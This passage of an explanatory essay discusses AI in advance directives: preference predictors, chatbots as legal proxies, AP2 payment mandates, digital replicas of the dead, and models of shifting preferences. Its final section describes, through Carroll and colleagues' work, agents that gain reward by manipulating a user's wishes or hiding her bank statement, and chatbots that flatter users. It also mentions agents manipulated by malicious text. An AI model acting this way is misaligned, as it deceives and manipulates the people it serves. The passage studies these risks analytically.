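Annoni accepts the moral claim but argues that predictions still fail to respect autonomy, because respecting it depends on the patient having made a decision. If satisfying someone's presumed preferences were enough, he adds, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably approve. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that a competent patient's actual choice always comes first, so the placebo would be wrong on their view too. When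 nobody can ask the patient, Earp and colleagues keep the usual order, in which her directive comes before any inference about her values.

That answers the placebo example, but it also means accepting that a directive outranks a prediction. Funer and Hempeler explain why, using an argument from Buchanan and Brock. Both are evidence of what someone wants, but signing a directive is also an act, like making a promise or a will. If a model were 95 percent sure that a man would have left his house to a charity, nobody would think he had done so.

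The difference between a prediction and a directive is clearest when the person now seems content. Suppose Margo had never signed her refusal of treatment, and a model had inferred from her emails that she would refuse. Dworkin's argument for following that refusal would be much weaker, because she would never have exercised her right to decide. A prediction should therefore give way to the person's current wishes and welfare much more easily than a directive does.

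There is also some doubt about what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently out of fear. Their example is a patient who refuses an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. This goal is humane, but none of the experiments tested it, since they all scored predictions against what people actually chose. The goal also lets developers explain away a wrong prediction by saying the patient was wrong about herself.

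### Agreeing to be predicted

Many people seem willing to have a predictor involved. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which 78.9 percent of 1,169 respondents would want one used if a car accident left them unable to decide. Of 26 people who had acted as proxies, 21 were in favor, and the rest thought decisions should follow the patient's best interests. But wanting a predictor used is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to do what it recommends.

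Prior consent would make a real difference, depending on what the person consents to. While she has capacity, Nora could read the model's predictions, correct the wrong ones and sign the corrected list. The list would then be her instructions, and it would hardly matter that software had drafted it. She should record her own answers before seeing the model's, as ACPAgent's users did.

Or she could agree in advance to predictions that she will never see. This is closer to appointing a proxy, because she would be choosing who or what works out her wishes. That choice would be her own decision, even though the later predictions would not be, so it partly answers Annoni's objection. But Nora knows how her daughter thinks, and she can't know what a model will infer from 40,000 emails.

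Her consent would therefore need limits. She could allow the model to read her medical records and letters but not her browsing history, and to advise about hospital admissions but not resuscitation. Rid and Wendler's three ways of using a prediction would be sensible options to list on the form, and she could set the level of confidence a prediction must reach before anyone relies on it. She still couldn't consent for her brother, and the model would also read his side of their correspondence.

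If a patient never gave consent, Earp and colleagues mention asking the proxy, using only public information, going ahead anyway or not using a P4, but they don't choose among these options. Asking the proxy is the most natural option, since someone already has to make the decision for the patient. People who want no prediction should also be able to record that, and a hospital would have to check for such a refusal before opening their email.

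## Naming an AI system as a legal agent

If Nora agreed in advance to let a model predict her wishes, a human would still make the decision. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, the Hastings Center Report essay, considers "roboagents", chatbots that a patient has authorized to make medical decisions once the patient loses capacity. The main American model laws don't allow appointing a chatbot this way, but Nora can already arrange something close to it.

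### A trained companion or an untrained chatbot

The essay describes two kinds of roboagent, a personal AI companion and a chatbot that has not been trained on the patient's values and preferences.

Someone without close relatives might appoint the untrained chatbot because they prefer a capable model's judgment to that of a guardian they have never met. Unless somebody gave it evidence about the patient, the chatbot could not use substituted judgment and would have to judge the patient's best interests. *Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, reports that a physician, an ethicist and a medical student at the university gave five chatbots three clinical dilemmas, including one about a chatbot as a medical surrogate. They concluded that chatbots could not yet make ethical decisions independently, though three scenarios can't establish what newer models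 can do. The companion would have more information about the patient, but ACPAgent also had information about its users' values, and it mostly repeated their previous answers.

The essay raises concerns about autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being. Refusing Nora's choice of a chatbot would override her autonomy, since choosing a proxy is one of the decisions that advance directives exist to protect. But her choice would mean less if the company replaced the model she had come to trust. Bias in a popular chatbot would also affect thousands of patients, whereas Nora's daughter, who may have odd ideas about hospitals, decides for only one.

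A patient's consent to a proxy is harder to judge when the proxy is an AI companion than when it is a daughter. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model law for American states, sets a fairly easy test for appointing a proxy. The patient has to recognize who the proxy is and understand the general nature of their relationship. Nora could pass this test for her daughter on a day when she couldn't follow an explanation of dialysis. If she thought her AI companion was fond of her and would be hurt if she chose someone else, it is doubtful that she would understand their relationship.

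Relatives may accept a roboagent more readily than a prediction. CBHD's *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive* argues that family members are more likely to defer to a decision-maker if they know the patient authorized that person. They can also ask the patient to explain the choice while she is still able to. Both points could make Nora's daughter more willing to defer to a roboagent, provided Nora tells her about it now. They help the doctor less. A doctor can argue with a daughter and share responsibility for a hard decision with her, but one who stops a ventilator on a chatbot's instructions may feel solely responsible for the death.

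### Who can hold the role

The 2023 Act defines an "agent", the legal term for a proxy, as "an individual appointed under a power of attorney for health care", and an individual as "an adult or emancipated minor". The Act also defines a broader term, "person", that includes businesses and government agencies, but does not use it for this role. Nora therefore can't appoint a chatbot or the company that runs it. The Act has legal force only in states that adopt it, and other states have their own rules.

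The rules for money are looser. The Alabama and Mississippi bills, which the Mississippi Secretary of State has published side by side, are based on another model law, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Both define an agent as "a person granted authority to act for a principal". The principal is whoever grants the power, and a person can be a corporation, a trust or "any other legal or commercial entity". Software isn't a legal entity, but Nora could appoint a company that uses software to manage her money. The company would hold the power and be responsible for how it used it. This is probably the closest she can get to appointing an AI system.

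*Design-Centered HRI Governance for Healthcare Robots* quotes Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would surely include refusing surgery. It has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, so a patient who knowingly chose a chatbot as a proxy might have given it up. The validity of the appointment would still depend on national law, because Article 22 doesn't cover who can be a proxy.

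If Nora named her chatbot anyway, the appointment would presumably fail. Under the 2023 Act, the decision would then pass down a list of default decision-makers. The list starts with anyone she has identified less formally, then her spouse, then her adult children and parents, and it ends with any adult who has shown special care for her and knows her values. For Nora, this probably means her daughter. Someone without relatives or close friends may have nobody on the list, and the rule that an agent must be human is hardest on them.

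There are still good reasons for the limit. A proxy under the Act has a fiduciary duty to act with reasonable care and put the patient's wishes and interests first. A court can enforce that duty against Nora's daughter, but a chatbot has no money to pay damages and loses nothing if it is removed. Any law permitting roboagents would need to make a company responsible for them and exclude some companies from that role. The Act already bars a nursing home's owners and staff from acting as proxy for a resident unless they are related to the resident, because the proxy should be independent of the home. A chatbot supplied by the home would raise the same problem.

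### Why authority ends, and how to make it last

In ordinary agency law, one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control, as the lawyer Scott McKinney explains in *Agentic AI and Other New Developments*. A principal who can no longer give or withdraw instructions has lost that control. Traditionally, the agent's authority therefore ended when the principal lost capacity, which is when an ill person needs the help.

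Legislatures solved this with the durable power of attorney, which does not end when the principal loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, every power of attorney is durable unless the document expressly says otherwise. The power takes effect on signing, though Nora could postpone it until she loses capacity and choose who decides when that has happened. If she chose nobody, a physician or licensed psychologist would decide in writing.

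Incapacity in this law also covers people who are missing, detained, or unable to return to the United States. A durable power could therefore cover someone of sound mind who can't reach a phone. Unless the document sets a limit, a power that Nora signs at 74 is still valid when she is 90. That is convenient, but it also means there is no set date when anyone has to check whether the arrangement still suits her.

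Mississippi's version excludes health care decisions, so Nora would need a second document for those. The 2023 Act's drafters recommend separate documents in any case.

Even durable authority ends when Nora dies, because a proxy represents a living person. The one exception is that if her daughter pays a bill in good faith before she actually knows of the death, the payment still binds the estate. Software makes this rule harder to apply. Suppose the hospital emails the news at nine, the AI agent processes the message and pays the gas company at ten, and Nora's daughter reads the email at noon. A court would have to decide whether information in the agent's inbox counts as the daughter's knowledge.

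### Objecting and revoking under the 2023 Act

A health care proxy's power normally begins only when a professional examines the patient and finds that she lacks the capacity to make the decision. Neither the proxy nor the patient's relatives can make that finding. An AI agent's record of Nora's muddled messages might be a good reason to arrange an examination, but it could not replace one.

Nora can object to the finding in speech, in writing or by any act that makes her objection clear. Except in an emergency, the proxy's power then stops until a second professional or a court agrees that she lacks capacity. If she asks for life-sustaining treatment and others want to use the finding to withhold it, a court has to rule, even if a second professional agrees with the finding. If Margo pleaded for the treatment she had refused in her directive, her doctors would therefore have to go to court,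 except in an emergency, before following it as Dworkin wanted.

Revoking works in a similar way. Nora can revoke by doing anything that clearly shows her intention, such as telling a nurse, unless a court or a properly confirmed finding has established that she lacks the capacity to revoke. That capacity is separate from the capacity to choose a treatment. The drafters give the example of someone who can't follow a complex medical decision but knows that she has fallen out with her sister and no longer wants her as proxy.

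For mental health care only, the Act lets states allow a "Ulysses clause", a version of the self-binding directives that many people with bipolar disorder support. In it, the patient describes a kind of crisis during which they can't revoke the directive. Because this lets doctors disregard an otherwise valid change of mind, the clause has to be in a separate document. Two adult witnesses must be physically present and attest that the patient seemed to understand the clause and chose it freely. An ordinary health care power of attorney needs only one witness, who can attend by video.

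The clause keeps the directive in force, but somebody still has to find that the patient lacks capacity before using it. In the reviews that Funer and Hempeler cite, about 40 to 45 percent of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity for treatment decisions, so more than half could still refuse treatment. The clause therefore doesn't help in the early days of mania. It would do even less for someone like Daniel, who wants a chatbot to refuse him a loan. The duty to follow a patient's instructions falls on health professionals and institutions, and a chatbot company is normally neither.

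### Using software through a human proxy

Nora can appoint her daughter and require her to consult the AI system. The 2023 Act lets patients leave instructions about "how a health-care decision will be made and communicated" and whom to consult, and the proxy has to follow a patient's directions. Nora might write:

> Before deciding whether I go into hospital, my daughter must read what my AI agent has recorded about my wishes. She does not have to follow its advice. If she can't reach the agent within an hour, or it no longer exists, she should decide without it.

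The last sentence matters because the software may well be discontinued before Nora dies. The second sentence keeps the daughter from simply passing on the software's advice. Nora could try ordering her to do whatever it recommends, but a proxy also has to exercise care and follow the patient's known wishes. If the daughter passed on advice she believed was wrong, she would hardly be doing either. The Act's sample form has a box that lets the proxy depart from written instructions if she thinks something else would be better for the patient. If Nora leaves the box blank, her daughter must follow the instructions even when she disagrees, so Nora should think carefully about whether to tick it.

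Alternatively, Nora's daughter could use the AI agent as her own tool. She would hold a durable power of attorney over Nora's money and have the software pay the gas bill under her supervision. Nora's document wouldn't need to mention AI, although it would help if it expressly permitted her daughter to take over the account and if Nora checked in advance that the provider allows this.

Software can also matter legally without holding any role. Under the 2023 Act, a health care instruction needs no witness, signature or set form, and it can be spoken. Something Nora tells her chatbot about ventilators could therefore count as an instruction that her doctors must follow. A later instruction revokes an earlier one wherever they conflict, so if she typed that she would rather die than go back to the hospital, somebody might argue that she had changed her signed directive. A court could decide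 that she was only complaining. She could make that ruling more likely by writing in the directive that remarks to the chatbot don't count until she has confirmed them to a person.

### Who answers for a mistake

Lawyers generally treat an AI system as a "mere instrumentality" of whoever uses it, according to McKinney. If Nora has capacity when she asks her AI agent to book a hotel, she has to honor the booking. If her daughter later runs the agent under a power of attorney, a booking it makes would normally still bind Nora, but the daughter might have to compensate her for careless supervision.

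The awkward period comes after Nora loses capacity and before anybody takes over, when the agent is still acting on her old instructions but nobody is directing it. McKinney suggests that when an AI system goes wrong, courts could ask whether the responsible party was negligent in its design, training or supervision. If nobody was supervising the agent, courts might look to the company, particularly if it had good reason to know that its customer was confused.

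Suing the company would raise the unsettled question of whether an AI agent is a "product". McKinney compares two cases. One court held that the video game Mortal Kombat was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its ideas and expression. Another held that Lyft's app was a product, because the claim concerned a defect in the app that had allegedly distracted a driver. Paying the same gas bill twice looks more like the defect in Lyft's app, while bad advice about a ventilator is closer to the content of the game. Patients would therefore have less protection where mistakes are most serious.

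In medical decisions, the 2023 Act protects a proxy who makes a good-faith effort to fulfil her duties, even if her decision was unreasonable. Nora's daughter would therefore probably not be liable for honestly relying on poor advice from the agent. The Act also protects doctors who comply with a decision by another person whom they reasonably believe to have authority. A doctor who took orders directly from a chatbot would struggle to use that defense, because a chatbot isn't a person. Hospital lawyers would thus have a strong reason to ignore chatbots even if patients began naming them as their agents.

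Ignoring the patient's own valid instructions is riskier for a professional or institution, because the Act suggests damages of at least $50,000 for intentionally breaking the duty to comply. A patient who fears that nobody will listen to her AI agent would do better to put what she has told it into instructions of her own.

### Signed permission for purchases

Even when Nora's agent acts properly, a shop can't easily tell whether she authorized a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and how it can pay.

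AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* includes a mode for purchases in the user's absence, which works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate containing limits, such as which shops it can use and how much it can spend.
2. The user reviews the limits on a screen that ordinary software controls, without a language model, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The resulting signed mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use it.
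3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that exact transaction.
4. The shop and the payment companies check both mandates with ordinary code and return signed receipts.

The designers treat every AI agent as a potential attacker because they assume nobody can reliably stop malicious text from manipulating an agent. A manipulated agent could still buy the wrong shoes, but it couldn't spend more than the mandate allows.

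AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits that a payment mandate can set on the recipient, amount, frequency and total budget. Nora could use these to allow the donkey sanctuary $40 a month, up to twelve times and $480 in all. But none of the listed limits covers her condition that the payments stop when her savings fall below $20,000. Developers can define new limits, but whoever checks the mandate must reject it if it contains a limit their software doesn't recognize. Rejection would protect Nora's savings, but the sanctuary would receive nothing.

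The recommended expiry is the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, which is one hour in the documentation's sample mandates. Short periods limit fraud, but Nora needs permissions that last through years of dementia. If she has to renew them, her fingerprint will prove who she is but not that she understands what she is approving. A shop that can't confirm that a purchase meets the limits can also ask for the user's direct approval, which would again leave the decision to someone who may tap "yes" to anything.

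AP2's documentation appears to have no rule for a user who loses capacity or dies. A mandate that Nora signed in January would still pass every check in June, even if she had died in March. The signatures would prove what she approved but not that she had capacity at the time. Mandates can serve as evidence in a payment dispute, but the specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

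The protocol is also at an early stage. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released the version that allows purchases in the user's absence. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, two FIDO working groups took on the subject, one for delegating actions to AI agents and one for payments. The payments group is also developing Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user's permission passes between the parties, while Verifiable Intent lets them check independently what the user approved. In late July, a tracker by the company Lumar (2026) listed early pilots of AP2 but no verified use by an outside company in a live service.

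Those working groups could make mandates fit durable powers of attorney. AP2 describes the user as the person who provides the financial authority, and has no separate role for a daughter signing for her mother. With such a role, Nora's daughter could renew the sanctuary's mandate every year and attach proof of her own authority. The payment companies could then reject the mandate if somebody had told them that Nora had died or revoked that authority. Each renewal would also give her daughter a reason to check how much of Nora's savings remained.

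## Instructions for an AI replica after death

When Nora dies, her daughter's power of attorney ends and her agent should stop paying the gas bill. But her emails, photographs and voice messages will still exist, and her daughter could turn them into a chatbot that answers as Nora might have. Nora can say now whether she wants that. Ideally she would do so in a separate document, because participants in Sim and colleagues' study wanted such systems kept apart from care planning.

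Instructions about a replica differ from the rest of Nora's directive because she will be dead when they apply, so she can't suffer from them or object to them. Dworkin would still say she has a critical interest in how people remember her. But only the bereaved can be upset by what the replica tells them, and they can't ask Nora whether it portrayed her accurately.

### How a replica is made

The software behind these replicas uses generative AI to sift through a person's texts, photos, recordings and videos, according to Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* For a text-only version, a developer can put samples of the person's writing in a language model's prompt or fine-tune the model on them, as with a P4. Voice-cloning software can then speak the answers. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) describes a woman who built a "Dadbot"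 from ChatGPT and voice software. She argued with it during a two-hour session and found it surprisingly hard to say goodbye.

Replicas differ in how much they invent. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his father, Fred, that replies only with exact quotations from papers Fred left. Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024) is about replicas that produce new statements in the person's manner and may also take actions. If somebody asks about an election held after Fred's death, the quoting chatbot has nothing relevant to quote, while a generative ghost will produce an opinion. Marchegiani's case for quoting patients instead of simulating them applies here too, because a family can check a quotation. Nora could allow a chatbot that only quotes her and forbid one that invents statements.

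### What the author can settle

Morris and Brubaker list the main design choices for an AI replica. They drew the list from news reports, startups' descriptions and their own expertise, so it is a good guide to the questions Nora should settle, but not to which options work best.

Nora can make the replica herself or authorize somebody else to do it, for instance in her will. One company, Re;memory, films and interviews its customers for seven hours. Making the replica herself would let Nora choose what goes in, which matters because she has been hiding her falls from her daughter. Leaving out messages about the falls would be safer than telling the replica not to mention them, because a model may still infer a secret from patterns in the data, and a thief may be able to extract the data with carefully chosen prompts.

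A replica can also start before death, as software that answers email in the person's style and carries on afterwards. Nora's agent is an obvious candidate. An early start would let her correct it, but the agent will also collect several years of confused and repetitive messages caused by her dementia. Unless she sets a cutoff date for the material, her grandchildren may end up talking to a replica that imitates her symptoms.

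She then has to decide whether the replica should change. A static replica keeps the interests and manner she had when she died, while an evolving one may eventually become quite unlike her. She could try to allow new facts but no new opinions, but that is hard to maintain. If the replica learns about her granddaughter's wedding, for example, it will have to say something about the groom, and that would probably involve a new opinion.

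Morris and Brubaker also imagine ghosts that earn money for their families, help manage trusts or settle arguments over what a will means. Settling arguments over a will is especially risky, because the replica would add new statements to a document whose author can no longer explain it. Nora could limit her replica to talking, but she would still have to choose whether it speaks as her or about her. Morris and Brubaker think a mourner is more likely to come to believe the dead person is still there if the replica speaks as that person.

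A person can also decide when her replica should end. A few months might suit a family in early grief, whereas a replica that serves as an archive of a dying language should last indefinitely. If the company closes or the payments stop, relatives may grieve a second time, which Morris and Brubaker call a "second death". An end date would at least give them time to prepare. Morris and Brubaker also want an emergency override, since somebody could hack a replica, or an abusive husband could design his own to keep tormenting his family.

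### Nobody to check it against

Park and colleagues could test their simulations against living people. Nora could run a similar test now by answering fifty questions before seeing the replica's answers. If the two sets of answers matched poorly, she would have good reason to abandon the project. A close match would be some evidence that the replica represents her views on the life she knew, but it couldn't show what she would have thought of events after her death.

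A court case in Arizona shows how much can depend on such guesses. Gabriel Horcasitas killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in 2021. For the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's family made an AI avatar of him from family photos and a YouTube video, and wrote a statement for it. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that his sister, Stacey Wales, avoided anything she wasn't sure he would say. So she didn't have the avatar forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence.

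The judge gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the conviction but overturned the sentence, ruling that it was a "fundamental error" to allow the video and rely on it.

Wales was careful, but her brother had left her no instructions for a replica. A generative ghost would have been riskier than her script, because it would probably have answered if somebody had asked whether it forgave the killer. A person writing a directive can reduce this risk by listing subjects on which the replica must either quote them or stay silent. Nora's list might include forgiveness, her will and which relative she loved best. She could also rule out any use of the replica in court.

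### When the family doesn't want it

Even a faithful replica that the deceased wanted can do harm. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) use three fictional products to show how in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*. The scenarios can't show how often such harm occurs, and research on how replicas affect grieving adults is limited, but none of the scenarios requires new technology.

In the story closest to an AI directive, a dying man called Henry secretly builds a replica of himself with a service called Stay and prepays for twenty years. After the funeral, his adult children, Simon and Rebecca, receive a link to it. Simon ignores it, but the service keeps sending him notifications, including emails the replica wrote. Rebecca talks to the replica and finds the conversations comforting at first, then exhausting. When she asks the company to turn it off, the company refuses because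 its contract was with Henry.

The problem is that the company follows Henry's instructions exactly, whereas Henry, if he were alive, could notice that Simon was upset and stop. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose mutual consent. The person whose data goes into a replica should agree to it, and so should everyone it is meant to talk to, before it first contacts them. They should also be able to leave at any time. A replica should stay on its own platform and send no reminders outside it. Henry loses very little under these rules, since he had no right to his children's attention, and Simon could have left a letter from him unopened.

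In another story, Bianca makes a replica of her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were widely known and so never could agree or refuse. Bianca uses the free version, and one evening, as she cooks her grandmother's carbonara, the replica recommends ordering it from a delivery company. Bianca decides she has disrespected Laura's memory, but the service lets her delete only her account, not the replica. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want providers to retire a replica when the person who supplied the data asks, or when it has not been used for a long time.

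This works for Bianca, but family members may disagree with each other. If Nora's daughter wanted to keep the replica and her brother found it unbearable, he could leave the service, which would solve most of the problem without deleting the replica. If he still objected to its existence, somebody would have to decide whether to keep it, and Nora could name that person in advance.

In the third story, Anna spends her last months training a replica to comfort her eight-year-old son, Sam. The replica corrects him when he speaks of her in the past tense, and later describes the two of them meeting in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults and warn users of the risks. Anna and her husband both agreed to the replica, so a rule requiring only parental consent would not have protected Sam.

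### What the law covers

The law works tolerably well in Val Kilmer's case. The actor died in 2025, and filmmakers have since recreated his face and voice for a film with his estate's consent. Kilmer had already allowed AI to reconstruct his voice for an earlier film, and his family believes he would have wanted this role.

At least three states provide such protection by law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) added digital replicas to an existing law on the use of dead people's identities. New York amended its own law in December 2025, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* reproduces the current text. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026) took effect in June 2026.

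| State | Whose replica the law covers | Uses that need consent | What an offender may owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it | A realistic voice or image in a film, video or sound recording | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater |
| New York | Professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians domiciled in the state at death | A realistic voice or image in a film, video, sound recording or live musical performance | $2,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus profits |
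| Washington | Anyone | A deceptive voice or image in products, advertising or fund-raising | A $3,000 penalty, plus damages and profits |

All three have exceptions or limits that the table leaves out. California and New York, for example, allow satire and many biographical works. Protection lasts 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York.

Nora was never famous, so only Washington's law would clearly cover her, and only if someone used a deceptive likeness of her commercially or to raise money. If her daughter builds a chatbot of Nora at home for her own comfort, these rules on replicas probably won't stop her. Their definitions cover voices and images, so they exclude a chatbot that only writes like Nora. According to ElderLawAnswers, the proposed federal NO FAKES Act also leaves a gap for private use because it concentrates on commercial uses.

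Another weakness of these laws is that they treat a person's likeness as property that passes to the heirs, who then give or refuse consent. Nora's daughter, who made the replica, would probably inherit the right to object to it.

Laws on companion chatbots could protect some people who use replicas. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, describe common requirements to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to safeguard minors. Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027. These requirements could help a child like Sam where the laws' definitions include commercial replicas, but they don't cover whether someone like Laura agreed to be imitated.

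French data protection law comes closer to recognizing the instruction itself. It lets people leave directions for keeping, deleting or passing on their personal data after death, and name someone to carry them out. Nora could use such a law to have an email company delete her account, but it would help much less with copies already on her daughter's phone.

### What to put in a will

ElderLawAnswers recommends a clause that expressly permits or forbids "AI persona replication". It also suggests naming a digital fiduciary, a person with authority to manage, pause or delete the replica, and setting aside money for its running costs. Nora's clause might read:

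> My daughter may make a chatbot from letters and emails I wrote before 2027. It may quote me but may not make up new statements or imitate my voice. Nobody has to use it. My brother may delete it at any time and must delete it two years after my death.

Nora should write this with a lawyer rather than a public chatbot. In February 2026, a federal court ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that attorney-client privilege did not protect material a person had generated with a public AI tool. Anyone contesting her will could try to use such chats as evidence that she was confused, a real danger given her Alzheimer's diagnosis.

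A clear clause can still be hard to enforce. Nora's executor, who settles her estate, can refuse to hand over her laptop or the contents of her accounts. But the executor can't take back the thousands of messages Nora sent her daughter, and will probably have finished settling the estate long before her daughter thinks of making a replica.

Nora has two stronger options. She could leave the rights in her likeness to her brother, so that a company selling a replica in Washington might need his consent instead of her daughter's. Or she could make part of her daughter's inheritance conditional on not creating a replica. A court might uphold that condition, but few parents would want to withhold money from a grieving child for creating one. For a private replica, the clause will mostly serve to tell her daughter what Nora wanted, and it will be more persuasive if Nora includes her reasons.

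Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska doubt that companies offering replicas can reliably verify a dead person's consent, so they propose that companies ask customers whether the person ever talked about how they wished to be remembered. A customer who has already decided to make a replica can easily click past that question. Companies could more easily check a public register of refusals, as hospitals can with a register of organ donors. A register of refusals wouldn't bind everyone, since Nora's daughter could still run a downloaded model on her own computer.

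## Whose preferences count when a person's preferences change

Instructions about a replica apply once Nora can no longer change her mind, but most of her other instructions apply while she still can. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether the person who wrote a directive or the person as she is now should prevail, but they took the wishes of both as given. An agent that talks to Nora every day can change her wishes, sometimes because it earns a higher score when she wants something else.

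### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the machine can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function that scores each step. The machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the user wants, and it normally stays the same.

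*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows a person's preferences to change. Its opening example is close to a self-binding directive. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she gave the first instruction.

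The model has five parts. In Nora's case they could be:

- *S*, the states of the world, such as how much she has in savings.
- Θ (theta), her possible states of mind. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how she would judge the agent's actions, such as her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
- *A*, the agent's possible actions, such as paying the donkey sanctuary, stopping the payment or talking to her about donkeys.
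- *T*, the transition rule. Given the present *s* and θ and the agent's action *a*, it gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next state of mind.
- *R*, a set of reward functions, one for each state of mind. *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that Nora in state of mind θ would give to action *a* when it turns *s* into *s′*.

Because *T* includes θ, what the agent does today can affect what Nora wants tomorrow. Each θ also assigns a score to any step, including steps that happen when she is in a different state of mind. The author and the present person can therefore rate the same payment differently, even one that the agent will make in three years.

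If one policy is best according to every θ that Nora could reach, the agent can follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to choose whose scores to use.

### Nora's donation in numbers

Suppose that when Nora writes her directive, she gives 10 points to continuing the $40 donation and none to stopping it. Three years later, she gives 2 points to continuing and 7 to stopping. The last column shows her scores if the agent has talked her into liking the donation again.

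| | Author | Present person | Sum of the two | Present person after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the directive | 10 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Ignore the directive | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Her initial preferences favor the directive by 10 to 0, and her current ones favor ignoring it by 7 to 2. Added together, they favor the directive by 12 to 7.

An agent whose reward depends on her later preferences earns 7 if it leaves her views alone and stops the payment, and 9 if it persuades her and keeps paying. It therefore gains 2 points by persuading her, whether or not the donation is good for her. If it could more easily persuade her to give stopping 12 points, it would do that instead. The sum doesn't remove this incentive, because persuading her raises the total for following the directive from 12 to 19.

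The agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose persuading her takes a month of unwelcome payments, which she rates at 2. Over *n* months, persuading her earns 2 + 9(*n* − 1) points, and stopping the payment at once earns 7*n*. An agent that plans three months ahead would stop the payment (21 points against 20), but one that plans four months ahead would persuade her (29 against 28). Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that adds up scores as they come in always has an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher scores on average.

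Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either. A misleading headline earns a click immediately, but the reader loses trust later, and a system that plans one step ahead doesn't take that loss into account.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, θ₀ is Nora's state of mind at the start, θₜ at a given step, and θₙ at the end.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
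|---|---|---|
| Initial | θ₀ at every step | Can hold her to old wishes, however unhappy they now make her |
| Real-time | θₜ at each step | Rewards changing her early and collecting higher scores later |
| Final | θₙ at every step | Ignores all earlier objections if she approves in the end |
| Myopic | θₜ, looking only one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Natural shifts | The states of mind she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
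| Constrained real-time | θₜ, but the system may not alter how her mind develops | May leave the system with little it is allowed to do |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ, none of which may rate the result below inaction | May permit only inaction when they disagree |

Common training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training recommendation systems on clicks is close to the real-time objective. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is close to the final one, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

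The initial objective is the natural choice for a directive. Under it, the donation earns 10 points whatever the present Nora thinks of it, so the agent has no reason to change her mind unless she can stop the donation. If she can cancel the payment at her bank, the agent has a reason to persuade her not to, or to keep the bank statement from her. Pursuing the initial objective can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

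The natural-shifts objective protects Nora from changes her agent makes to her preferences, but it treats changes caused by Alzheimer's as natural because she would have the disease even without the agent. It also depends on the chance that she would still hold the author's preferences without the agent. If that chance were 40 percent, and she would otherwise hold her present preferences, continuing the donation would score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 and stopping it would score 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. At 30 percent, stopping would score higher, at 4.9 to 4.4. After three years with the agent, no one could estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 30 percent from 40.

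ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, depends on what counts as inaction. If the donation is a standing order, doing nothing continues it, and the author would object to stopping. If the agent has to make each payment afresh, doing nothing ends the donation, and the present Nora would object to paying. The agent has to leave the default alone in both cases, so whoever set up the payment has decided the outcome. The rule does allow improvements that neither of them objects to. For example, the agent could continue a standing donation and also arrange a visit to the donkeys, if both the author and the present Nora liked that at least as much as the donation alone.

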